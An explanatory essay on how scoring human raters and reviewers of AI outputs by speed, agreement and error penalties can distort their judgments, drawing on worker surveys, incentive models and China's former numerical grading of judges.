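# How scoring human overseers distorts their judgment of AI outputs

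## Who judges AI outputs, and how are they scored?

A human overseer is anyone whose task is to judge AI outputs. Some overseers grade a system's answers so that its developer can train or test it. Others review a system's recommendations before they take effect, and decide whether to approve a loan, accept a diagnosis or publish a piece of text.

Many employers score the people who oversee AI outputs for them. The scores count how many items a person finishes, how often they agree with someone else, or how many of their decisions later turn out to be wrong. Managers use these scores to keep the work careful and honest. But a score can also change the judgment it measures, since a person who loses pay for slow work has a reason to read less. The longest record of such effects comes from courts, above all in China, which graded judges numerically and held them liable for mistakes. There is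 less evidence on overseers of AI, and it is more recent.

### Raters and reviewers

A rater compares or grades AI outputs so that developers can use the grades to train or test a model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure tablet, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is short and refers the person to a pharmacist. Answer B is longer and explains how the drugs interact, but gets one class of drug wrong. The rater reads both, picks the one they think is better and moves on to the next pair. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes a worker in India's account of the same kind of task, which involved checking and comparing two models' answers to one prompt for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI uses to hire people to train models.

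A reviewer must accept, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer may see an application for disability support alongside the AI's recommendation to refuse it. The officer can confirm the refusal, change its terms or grant the application. Departing from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The officer's choice determines whether the applicant gets the money, though it may never be used as training data.

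The rater's choice affects no user on the day, but it can affect users later, because developers use such choices to build a reward model. This model predicts which output people prefer, and developers use it to train another AI. They first collect many pairs of answers, each with the preferred answer marked. They then train the reward model to give every answer a number, adjusting it until the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher one (a formula turns the gap between the two numbers into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other). The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. Finally, the developers have the chatbot write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters in a hurry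 keep choosing answer B because it looks thorough, the reward model will give high numbers to answers that look thorough, and the chatbot will produce more of them.

### Three ways to score an overseer

A throughput score measures items finished or time spent per item. An agreement score measures how often an overseer agrees with other raters, a senior checker, a prepared answer or the AI itself. Error liability means penalising overseers for decisions later found wrong.

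In an invented example of how raters are scored, a rater named Dana compares eight pairs of answers in one sitting. Pairs 4 and 6 are gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with ordinary items to test the rater. Two other raters also judge the remaining six pairs and agree with each other every time. A month later, an expert reviews pairs 3 and 5.

| Pair | Minutes | Dana's choice | Reference | Expert's later finding |
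|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A | A (other raters) | not checked |
| 2 | 3 | B | B (other raters) | not checked |
| 3 | 9 | A | B (other raters) | Dana was right |
| 4 | 4 | B | B (gold question) | not checked |
| 5 | 5 | A | A (other raters) | Dana was wrong |
| 6 | 3 | A | B (gold question) | not checked |
| 7 | 6 | B | B (other raters) | not checked |
| 8 | 6 | A | A (other raters) | not checked |

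Dana spent 40 minutes on eight pairs, so the throughput score is twelve pairs an hour. Dana's agreement score is 83% when measured against the other raters (five pairs out of six) and 50% when measured against the gold questions (one out of two). Under an error liability rule that takes two dollars from a rater's pay for each mistake, Dana loses two dollars for pair 5.

Dana took nine minutes on pair 3, disagreed with both colleagues, and was right. Without that pair, her average time would fall to about 4.4 minutes and her agreement with the other raters would rise to 100%. On pair 5, all three raters agreed within the usual time and were wrong, but the time and agreement scores don't reveal the error. Only the expert's review shows that Dana was right on pair 3 and wrong on pair 5, and the expert reviewed just two of the eight pairs.

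The same three measures apply to the benefits officer. Throughput is the number of applications the officer closes in a day. Agreement is the share of decisions that match a supervisor's view or the AI's recommendation. Error liability means the officer is reprimanded if a tribunal later finds that the officer refused someone unlawfully.

### Time limits in practice

Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a September 2025 Guardian investigation of Google's contract raters. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, engaged thousands of raters in the United States to work on Google's chatbot Gemini for $16 to $21 an hour. Raters told the newspaper about tight deadlines and guidelines that kept changing. People without special expertise had to verify answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One rater, who felt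 pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, imagined a newly diagnosed patient searching for those very words. There were also complaints about pace during work on Gemini's predecessor, Bard. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, an account of a Bloomberg report, describes contractors from Appen and Accenture reviewing Bard's responses at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

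AWU-CWA, a union for employees and contractors of Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, give fuller figures on time limits in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, from 28 contracting firms, and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had "average estimated times" (AETs) for handling tasks, and more than half of that group thought the AETs were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week.

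In the interviews, one worker on Google projects described checking facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task. A rater at Telus, another contractor, said they had five minutes to judge whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video could run for three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. Another worker recalled a manager of Google rating projects telling the team to finish tasks faster or lose the work.

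Raters could not easily ignore such warnings. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays a WIRED report that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people from a Google project within two months, after workers had demanded better pay and conditions and tried to form a union. One contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, in the context of all the layoffs, the AET was "the almighty driver".

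Outlier has used a harsher version. Its workers told AlgorithmWatch, which conducted more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, that an on-screen timer runs while they work. When the allotted time is up, they can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they get nothing if the extra time also runs out. A teacher with a doctorate had to correct two problems before the timer ended, found only one, and faced no pay for the task. Because pay drops sharply at the deadline, a rater at minute 59 of a one-hour task has a strong reason to submit something.

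Appen measures staff at its site in the Philippines by their activity at the computer. Fairwork (2025), a research project that grades employers on working conditions, surveyed 129 data workers there, about 9% of the total, and held 14 interviews. On some projects staff must log eight hours of "tool time", the time they spend submitting tasks, and the software starts to count idle time after two minutes without activity. One in five respondents struggled to meet their targets and received reprimands for missing them. Repeated failure can lead to warnings and, after an improvement programme, dismissal. One annotator described asking colleagues to tap the mouse during a trip to the toilet, which makes the log show work that nobody did.

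### Unfamiliar subjects and Google's reply

Time pressure matters more when raters cannot decline what they do not understand. GlobalLogic's guidelines used to tell raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a TechCrunch report, based on internal documents, that new wording in December 2024 told raters not to skip prompts that require specialised knowledge. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the background. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor had thought skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better.

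Google answered that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so a person with no medical training can still usefully judge how a medical answer reads. That is a fair point about a single rating, but it holds for the whole collection only if whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes and separates judgments about style and format from those about accuracy.

Google's broader defence, to both Engadget and the Guardian, was that ratings measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms. Even if this is true, a company that relies on hurried ratings gets a poor measure of its product's quality, and may use that measure to choose between two versions of the product. Google's description also does not fit the whole industry. DataAnnotation, another rating platform, tells recruits in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that their work "directly influences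 how AI models learn and improve".

### Gold questions and removal from projects

Agreement scores are easier to document than time limits because the platforms explain them to customers. Appen, which claims a worldwide workforce of more than a million people, lets customers open a job with a quiz that raters must pass, according to its guide to test questions. Customers can then mix more gold questions in with the ordinary items, and they choose how often these appear and what accuracy raters must maintain. One setting hides the answers so that raters never learn which items were tests. Under Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings*, if a rater's accuracy drops below the minimum at any time, Appen removes the rater from the job and disregards all of that rater's answers.

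A gold question is a fair test only if its answer is sound. Clickworker, a competitor, also excludes people automatically after too many wrong answers, but its *Quality assurance has excluded me from a project. Why?* assures workers that the company uses only straightforward test questions. Such questions can catch a rater who is not reading, but they reveal much less about how well someone handles a pair like the ibuprofen answers, which differ in one technical detail. Appen recognises the opposite danger, that a question may be too ambiguous to be a fair test. Its raters can contest a question, and if the customer corrects it or switches it off, their scores rise and those who had been removed for failing may return.

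When an item has no prepared answer, other raters' answers can serve as the reference. Labelbox, which sells software for managing this work, offers both methods. With its *Benchmark* feature, the first five items in a worker's queue are gold questions, and later gold questions appear in no guaranteed order. For items that several people have labelled, Labelbox computes a consensus score from their agreement. By default, it treats the first set of labels submitted as the consensus until a checker picks another. Managers can look up each worker's average on both measures in the *Quality analysis* tools and filter throughput, efficiency and quality by worker in the *Performance dashboard*. Researchers have run experiments on whether paying people for agreement leads them to hide their own views, but the software records only whether their answers match.

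The workers being scored describe a less orderly system. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 50% of respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and 36% called them very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers that came up each day. A former Outlier worker with business expertise was marked down by a checker who had none, and had to appeal. This worker said managers often preferred to tell people to raise their average by producing more good scores, because a proper appeal takes labour. Among the survey respondents, 31% had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. Appen's Philippine site now has a written procedure for contesting quality audits, which the company updated during Fairwork's assessment.

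Liability for errors is harder to find in accounts of rating work, where the usual penalty for a bad record is removal, than in accounts of reviewing. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture on Google projects, told the union's researchers that since AI tools arrived, writers seemed to spend a quarter of the day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its own tool, not a writer, had introduced them, so the writers had to comb through old versions of the text. The proof changed little, because the writers had to fix all the tool's errors before the content reached the client anyway.

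### Speed as a warning sign

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described how hundreds of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to the outlet that published the article that it also uses human review to improve its models. A week later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) drew on internal documents and interviews to describe projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors check others' work for signs that a rater used AI to do it, such as finishing very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to tell the rater what made them suspicious. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

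Slow work thus costs money under Google's contractors, while fast work attracts suspicion under OpenAI's. The same reporting also shows why employers want scores. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. An employer who didn't score raters would have no easy way to detect this. A rater who chooses at random between two answers will match the known answer to a gold question about half the time, so a modest accuracy threshold would soon expose them.

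Nearly everything known about the effect of these practices comes from workers' accounts. The union and TechEquity found respondents through social media and worker networks, and Fairwork did not try to build a representative sample. People with grievances may well have been more likely to respond. More important, none of these investigations measured the quality of the ratings. When most workers under a time limit say it is often too short for accurate work, that is good evidence that they are under pressure but weak evidence that the limit causes errors. Testing for errors would require giving the same items to raters with and without the limit and comparing both sets of ratings with trustworthy answers.

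To check whether a judge decided a case correctly, another judge has to study the file and decide it again. To check whether Dana was right about pair 3, an expert has to repeat her nine minutes of work with more knowledge. Managers don't have time to arrange this for every decision, so they use measures that are easier to collect. Courts count cases closed and decisions that a higher court leaves standing, while rating managers count pairs finished and answers that match a reference. Unlike raters, judges have legal training and careers to protect, give written reasons, and aren't suspended by automated message. Courts are still a useful comparison because they kept records of their decisions long before anyone rated a chatbot, and some court systems changed their scoring rules on a known date, which lets researchers compare judgments before and after.

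## Why would a score change a judgment?

A score penalizes overseers for choices that would otherwise have no consequences for them, such as reading slowly or disagreeing with a colleague. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more likely people are to cheat on it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor.

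Neither law predicts the direction of the distortion. A reviewer under pressure might override the AI too rarely or too often, out of haste, caution or ambition. Some economic models do predict a direction, each based on a few assumptions about what a worker wants and what an employer can observe. Most of these models concern teachers, builders, office workers or judges, but the assumptions also fit many overseers of AI.

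### Fast work and careful work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker's attention is limited, so attending more to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured output. Unlike most earlier theorists, Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people do a certain amount of work without any bonus and don't much mind how they divide it among the tasks.

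Suppose one task is essential but impossible to measure, such as attention to detail, and another is easy to measure, such as finishing on time. On a fixed wage, the worker will split the time however the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker spends all the time on it, because only that task earns the bonus, and the resulting work has no value. The best contract in this case has no bonus, however accurate the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such a reward, and there the buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

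When the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential, the best bonus for measured work depends on how much unmeasured work the worker gives up. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is B1 − B2 × (C12/C22). B1 is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B2 is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, and it is calculated from the worker's costs of effort. If an extra unit of speed is worth $3 and displaces half a unit of care, which is worth $8 per unit, the best bonus is $3 − $4, or −$1. Since anyone can slow down without effort, the bonus in practice should be zero. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

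A quota has much the same effect as a bonus. A reviewer might catch 60% of errors by skimming an AI output for 4 minutes, or 90% by checking it fully for 10 minutes. Without a quota, the reviewer does six full checks an hour. A quota of 12 an hour leaves time for only two full checks (20 minutes) and ten skims (40 minutes), so the average catch rate falls from 90% to 65%. The table assumes that one output in ten contains an error and that the reviewer never rejects a sound one.

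| | No quota | Quota of 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed per hour | 6 | 12 |
| Average catch rate | 90% | 65% |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Approved outputs that contain an error | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The reviewer catches more errors per hour under the quota, but each approval is less reliable. Whether the quota does harm depends on what happens to unread outputs. If 12 outputs arrive each hour and the employer releases the unread half, six full checks catch only 45% of all errors, so the quota is an improvement. If unread outputs wait in a queue, the quota more than triples the share of faulty outputs among those released. For a person whose benefit claim depends on one approval, that share matters more than the number of errors caught per hour.

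*Nudges for Judges* (2021) applies the same reasoning to United States federal judges. In its model, a judge's chance of promotion rises with speed, which is easy to observe. Fairness is hard to observe, because checking it usually takes an appeal. Steps that make a case fairer, such as giving the parties more time to gather evidence, also make it harder to finish quickly. A stronger reward for speed therefore leads the judge to put more effort into speed and less into fairness. A second version of the model adds a deadline and a judge who tends to procrastinate. A large enough penalty for missing the deadline gets the judge to finish on time, but total effort stays the same or falls, because the judge signs the order and stops when more work might have improved it.

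These models don't imply that every throughput score is harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that factories that pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely, and a rating platform does something similar when it combines a timer with gold questions, which have known answers. But monitoring protects quality only in the work it covers, and easy gold questions don't check how raters judge difficult pairs.

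### Reporting what the boss thinks

An employer who cannot measure the quality of work directly can ask a manager to judge it, and reward workers based on that judgment. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers then have an incentive to conform to the manager's opinion. The reward is meant to encourage effort, but it also makes it profitable for workers to find out what the manager believes.

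*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only pay the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works well as long as the employee knows nothing about that estimate, because the employee's best guess at it is then an honest estimate of the true number. But if the employee can also pick up hints about what the boss thinks, the employee can earn more by using them. The boss gains nothing from the hints, because they only reflect the boss's own opinion.

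Suppose Dana, the rater from the earlier example, reads an answer carefully and decides it deserves an 8 out of 10. A senior checker will grade the same answer, and Dana loses a dollar for each point of difference. Based on the checker's past comments, she expects a 5, 6 or 7, each equally likely. Reporting her honest 8 would cost her two dollars on average, while reporting a 6 would cost about 67 cents, so she reports a 6. The checker also gave the answer a 6, and now believes that a second person has confirmed the grade.

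Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that firms must choose between incentives and honesty. They showed that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. An employer gets this benefit only with such a contract, so a rule that simply deducts a dollar per point of difference does not remove Dana's temptation.

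A different objection, from the blog post, is that a boss who understood the model would hide their opinion until the employee had reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who see disagreement with subordinates as a sign of incompetence.

People who review AI outputs often see the AI's recommendation before they decide. If their employer scores them on agreement with it, they don't have to study a checker's habits, as Dana does, to guess the reference. They can get a perfect score by accepting every recommendation unread.

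### Matching the other raters

When no boss grades the work, a platform can pay raters for matching each other, which game theorists call output agreement. In the simplest form, two people judge the same item and each earns a fixed sum if their answers match. The expected payment for an answer is then proportional to the chance that the other person gives it (*Peer Truth Serum*, 2017).

In the earlier example of two answers about ibuprofen, the longer one, B, contains an error. Dana spots the error and prefers A, but she thinks most raters will miss it and puts the chance that her peer chooses B at 70%. A match pays ten cents, so choosing A earns her three cents on average and choosing B earns seven. If she chooses B, that is strategic agreement, and the developer's data will lack the one judgment based on knowledge of the drugs.

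Expert knowledge is most at risk under this rule, because a peer is least likely to share it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives an example from a game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, has a better chance of earning points by typing "lynx".

Agreement pay can still produce honest answers if whatever answer a rater privately reaches is also the one the peer is most likely to have reached. Theorists call this condition self-domination. Easy items usually meet it, since a rater who sees a cat in a photo can expect others to see one, but Dana's pair doesn't. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) treats the condition as a strong assumption, and without it, agreement pay encourages raters to over-report the majority answer. More elaborate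 formulas can't completely fix this. If two raters have the same expectations about their peers but opposite views of the item, any payment rule based on the peer's report gives them the same expected pay for each answer. Both then do best by giving the same answer, so one of them has to misreport.

Even when the condition appears to hold, a rater with a borderline impression can do better by misreporting it. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, pointed out that people form finer impressions than a two-way label allows. In their main example, each rater's impression is a number, made up of a part common to all raters and a part of their own. The average impression is zero, and the designer asks raters to report "high" only above 0.1. Most raters with impressions above 0.1 expect the peer's to be above it too, and on average the chance is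 about 64%. But part of any above-average impression is luck, so if a rater's impression is 0.11, the peer's will probably be nearer to zero. The chance that it exceeds 0.1 is only about 48%, so this rater does better to report "low".

Once the borderline raters switch, the working threshold rises from 0.1 to perhaps 0.13. Raters just above the new threshold then have the same reason to switch, so it rises again. Frongillo and his coauthors expect this to continue until everyone reports "low" regardless of the item. A threshold that starts below zero falls until everyone reports "high". A threshold of exactly zero can hold, but any small disturbance starts it drifting. If a developer asks raters to flag only answers that are clearly more harmful than average, the model predicts that flags will become rarer over time under plain agreement pay, even if the answers don't improve.

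Raters may also settle on judging something easier than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, assumed that learning an item's real quality takes effort, but anyone can see its length, formatting or spelling at a glance. Suppose a match pays ten cents and careful reading takes effort that a rater values at one cent. Two careful readers agree on 80% of pairs, and a careful reader happens to prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A rater's average gain per pair, in cents, is then as follows.

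| | Peer reads carefully | Peer picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reads carefully | 7 | 5 |
| Rater picks the longer answer | 6 | 10 |

If everyone else reads carefully, reading carefully earns 7 cents and picking the longer answer earns 6. If everyone else picks the longer answer, doing the same earns 10 cents and reading carefully earns 5. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone, but everyone earns more when they all pick the longer answer. They don't need to collude to do this, because everyone can see which answer is longer. The platform's agreement score would rise from 80% to 100% if they all switched from careful reading to picking the longer answer.

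Gao and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond this simple payment rule. For any scheme that pays raters based only on one another's reports, without advance knowledge of how their opinions are distributed, there are situations in which all of them earn more by following a worthless cue. The theorem does not show that raters usually end up in such situations, and Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. Comparing some reports with a trusted evaluation, as gold questions do, gives raters a reason not to rely on the cue.

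### Unequal blame for two kinds of error

Error liability can distort a decision even when the reviewer has studied the case and has no wish to please anyone. A reviewer can err by overriding a correct recommendation, which carries a penalty of Lo, or by accepting a wrong one, which carries a penalty of Lm. If the reviewer believes the AI has a probability p of being wrong, overriding has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × Lo and accepting has one of p × Lm. A reviewer who wants to minimize the expected penalty therefore overrides only if p is greater than Lo/(Lo + Lm).

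With equal penalties, the threshold for overriding the AI is a 0.5 probability that it is wrong, so the reviewer follows the more likely view. If a wrong override is penalized four times as heavily as a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises to 0.8. A benefits officer who is 70% sure that the AI was wrong to recommend refusing an applicant then faces an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for accepting. To minimize the expected penalty, the officer accepts a refusal they think is probably wrong.

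The damage depends on how much each kind of error harms other people. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the officer should override any refusal that has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. An officer working under the 4-to-1 penalty instead leaves in place every refusal that has a 20% to 80% chance of being wrong.

Formal rules that look even-handed may still produce this result, because people are penalized only for the errors that someone finds. If supervisors audit 80% of overrides and 20% of acceptances, a wrong override is four times as likely to be penalized as a wrong acceptance, even if the penalties are equal on paper. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) mentions audits and backlash among the reasons why a person may have more to lose by departing from an algorithm than by following it. For example, a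 doctor may order a recommended test for fear of going against the algorithm's advice and missing a serious diagnosis. People also tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and the algorithm's advice can set the baseline from which they count losses. The paper's analysis implies that if users have more to lose by departing from a certain recommendation, designers should, under fairly general conditions, make the algorithm issue it less often.

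Unequal blame can also lead to too many overrides. If managers harshly punish a reviewer for every missed AI error but ignore needless corrections, the reviewer's threshold for overriding falls below a 0.5 probability of error, and the reviewer changes outputs that were probably right.

The penalties also affect how much a reviewer reads. Suppose a 4-minute skim could never make a reviewer more than 70% sure of an error. With a rejection threshold of 80%, the skim can't change the decision, so a reviewer who cares only about penalties has no reason to do it. A throughput quota that rules out longer checks would then lead a cautious reviewer to accept everything.

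### Disagreeing in order to look able

The reasons for conforming given so far all assume that disagreement harms the person who disagrees, but it can also help a career. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) models a judge whose only aim is to look competent to whoever decides on promotions. Earlier decisions in similar cases point to one ruling, and everyone knows how reliable those decisions are. The judge also forms a private reading of the case. Abler judges read cases more accurately, but only the judge knows his or her own ability. After the ruling, the losing side decides whether an appeal is worth the cost, and a higher court that hears the appeal finds the right answer.

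Able judges have good reason to trust their own reading of a case over earlier decisions, so contradicting earlier decisions makes a judge look able. Some less able judges, wanting to look able too, contradict earlier decisions that they should follow. The appeals process restrains them to a degree, because losing parties appeal more often against rulings that break with earlier decisions, and a reversal damages the judge's reputation. The least able judges therefore follow earlier decisions.

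Suppose that earlier decisions are right 80% of the time, and a judge whose private readings are right 70% of the time reads the case the other way. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the judge's reading is correct is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%. A judge who wanted only to be right, and had no appeal to rely on, would follow the earlier decisions. In Levy's model, however, every judge whose accuracy exceeds 62.5% contradicts earlier decisions when their own reading differs, however reliable those decisions are. This judge therefore issues a ruling with a 63% chance of being wrong. (The figure of 62.5% depends on Levy's assumption that judges' accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.)

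Better monitoring makes rulings worse in this model. If the people who decide promotions can work out the right answer in every case without waiting for an appeal, following earlier decisions no longer hides a weak judge, so more judges risk contradicting those decisions. Levy concluded that a promotion committee from outside the legal profession might lead to better rulings than a committee of senior judges, leaving aside which committee would choose better candidates.

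Levy's prediction applies to AI oversight where a superior studies a reviewer's decisions and judges their talent. A radiologist who often corrects the AI, and turns out to be right, may impress a head of department. The prediction fits platform raters poorly, because the software removes people below an accuracy threshold without judging their talent, and an unusual answer only lowers their score. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, explained both following and defying instructions with one account. People follow an instruction that contradicts their own evidence because the instruction itself contains information, but they may defy it when they alone know how good their evidence is and they want others to think them able.

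### Evidence that would separate the models

The override rate alone can't show whether a score has harmed judgment, because fewer overrides may mean that the AI has improved. The share of overrides that are right is more useful. Suppose an officer has doubts about forty AI recommendations and correctly judges the chance that each is wrong: 40% for ten, 60% for ten, 70% for ten and 90% for ten.

| Officer's aim | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Wrong recommendations accepted |
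|---|---|---|---|
| To be right | 30 | 73% | 4 |
| To avoid blame, with a 4-to-1 penalty | 10 | 90% | 17 |
| To look able, overriding whenever in doubt | 40 | 65% | 0 |

Under the blame model, heavier penalties for wrong overrides should leave few overrides, nearly all of them right, while errors accumulate among the accepted recommendations. A manager who looked only at the success rate of overrides would think the blame-avoiding officer the best of the three. Levy, by contrast, predicts that people with stronger career concerns will depart from earlier decisions more often, and that these departures will attract more appeals and fail more often. Testing either prediction requires rechecking a random sample of both accepted and overridden cases. Appeals are a poor substitute because the losing side chooses which cases to bring.

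If haste is the cause, removing the penalties while keeping the time limit should change little, because a reviewer who skims doesn't know about the errors they miss. Allowing more time should help a lot. Conformity should instead make people's scored reports differ from their private reports on the same items. If Dana names the drug error when nothing depends on her answer, but chooses B when a match earns ten cents, she noticed the error and the payment changed her report.

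Further experiments could show why raters conform. If raters are guessing the checker's opinion, their grades should change when they learn how the checker has graded in the past, and stop changing when the platform hides the checker's identity. If they have settled on an easy cue, adding empty sentences to an answer should raise its ratings more when pay depends on agreement than when it is flat, and raters should agree more with each other but less with experts. If they fear being blamed more for one kind of error than another, changing which error the employer punishes or audits should change their decisions, even if the time limit and what they know about others' opinions stay the same.

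## What happened when China graded its judges by numbers?

In 2008, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, began piloting the Case Quality Assessment System (CQAS), which scored judges on almost everything about their work that the court could count. The system combined the three kinds of score that employers now apply to overseers of AI. Judges gained points for closing cases quickly and for decisions that a higher court let stand, and lost points for decisions that another court later corrected. The Supreme People's Court took the system nationwide in 2011 and dropped it in the last days of 2014, even though the national score had risen almost every year.

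The leadership in Beijing could not easily tell whether about 120,000 judges in some 3,000 courts applied national law as intended. Local governments funded local courts and influenced who ran them, and patronage weakened supervision inside the courts. So a figure that every court calculated the same way looked more trustworthy than a superior's recommendation.

### Thirty-one indices and a league table

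*An Uphill Battle* (2016), by the legal scholar Peter Chan, describes 31 indices that fed three group scores, which produced one overall score for each court.

| Group | Share of overall score | Examples of indices |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 40% | Judgments corrected by another court, appeals |
| Efficiency | 30% | Cases closed within the legal time limit, cases closed per judge |
| Impact | 30% | Judgments enforced, petitions against the court, public satisfaction |

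The two most heavily weighted fairness indices both counted corrected judgments. One, worth 19% of the fairness score, covered first-instance judgments that a higher court changed or sent back because of an error. The other, worth 21%, covered judgments already in force that a court reopened and corrected. Fairness made up 40% of the overall score, so these two indices determined 16% of it. Five speed indices determined about another 14%. Provinces could adjust the weights.

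The fairness group also had an index for the quality of written judgments, but many courts ignored it, and those that used it tended to check the format. A draft rubric from the high court of Shaanxi province deducted points for more than six typing errors or for omitting the type of case. It also awarded points for clear reasoning, but gave graders much less guidance on how to recognise it. Raters of AI outputs who choose the longer answer because length is easy to see are similarly substituting a visible feature for quality.

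The Supreme People's Court compared each court's results with the highest, lowest and average in the country, but set no pass mark. Some provincial high courts published tables ranking the courts below them. A judge's personal score counted towards the division's score, and the division's towards the court's. Kinkel and Hurst (2015) found that ordinary judges could lose points on their own records for weak results, for example when a higher court sent a case back. A basic-level court in Shenzhen had to keep its reversal rate at or below 12%.

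Court leaders used the scores to set year-end bonuses, which could equal a judge's base salary in some cities. A judge who fell far behind on an important index might lose the bonus, be fined or be demoted. Court presidents and vice-presidents supervised the figures but also benefited from better ones, because they needed good rankings for their own promotions.

### Last in the city

Ng and Chan give the most detailed view of daily life under the CQAS. They obtained the 2012 internal newsletters of a busy basic-level court in a rich coastal city, which they call Court J. The court's trial management office, which monitored judges' work for the court's leaders, sent the newsletters to all judges at least once a week.

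One early issue reported that higher courts had corrected 102 of Court J's decisions between October 2010 and the end of 2011. They had changed 73 and sent 29 back for retrial, and all but five were civil cases. The reversal rate was 0.65%, the worst in the city. These figures imply about 15,700 cases in total, so ten fewer corrections would have lowered the rate only to 0.59%. If neighbouring courts had similar rates, a few appeals could decide which of them ranked last.

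Ng and Chan remark that Court J would have done very well in Shenzhen, where the limit was 12%. That is true only if both courts calculated the rate in the same way. Court J apparently divided its corrections by all its cases, and a court that divided by appealed cases alone would report a much higher rate for the same work.

Court J's leaders responded by reviewing every correction. In the first quarter of 2012, higher courts changed or sent back 16 cases. The leaders judged the original work "satisfactory" in eight of them, "basically satisfactory" in six and "unsatisfactory" in two. "Basically satisfactory" seems to have meant that the higher court did a better job but the trial judge did well enough given the workload. In one case, the intermediate court had ordered a retrial so that a bank could join as a plaintiff, which the reviewers thought unreasonable. In a hit-and-run case, the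 newsletter alleged that the defendant's sister had been sending letters to everyone and that the higher court wanted to keep itself out of trouble.

Leaders at the bottom of a ranking have an obvious motive to find fault with the court that put them there. But the intermediate court also had a stake, because the CQAS scored it partly on how often it reopened and corrected judgments from the courts below. For some kinds of correction, one court could raise its score only by lowering the other's. A reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake here than it would be from a court with nothing at stake.

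Court J was also behind on speed. In the first half of 2012, its newsletter printed lists of overdue cases twelve times, sorted into those open for 12 to 16 months, 16 to 18 months and more than 18 months. Each entry gave the filing date and the responsible judge's name. Some issues contained nothing else. In late March, the leaders told judges to report weekly on overdue cases and to set a closing date for every new case, and said they would have to answer for any date they missed.

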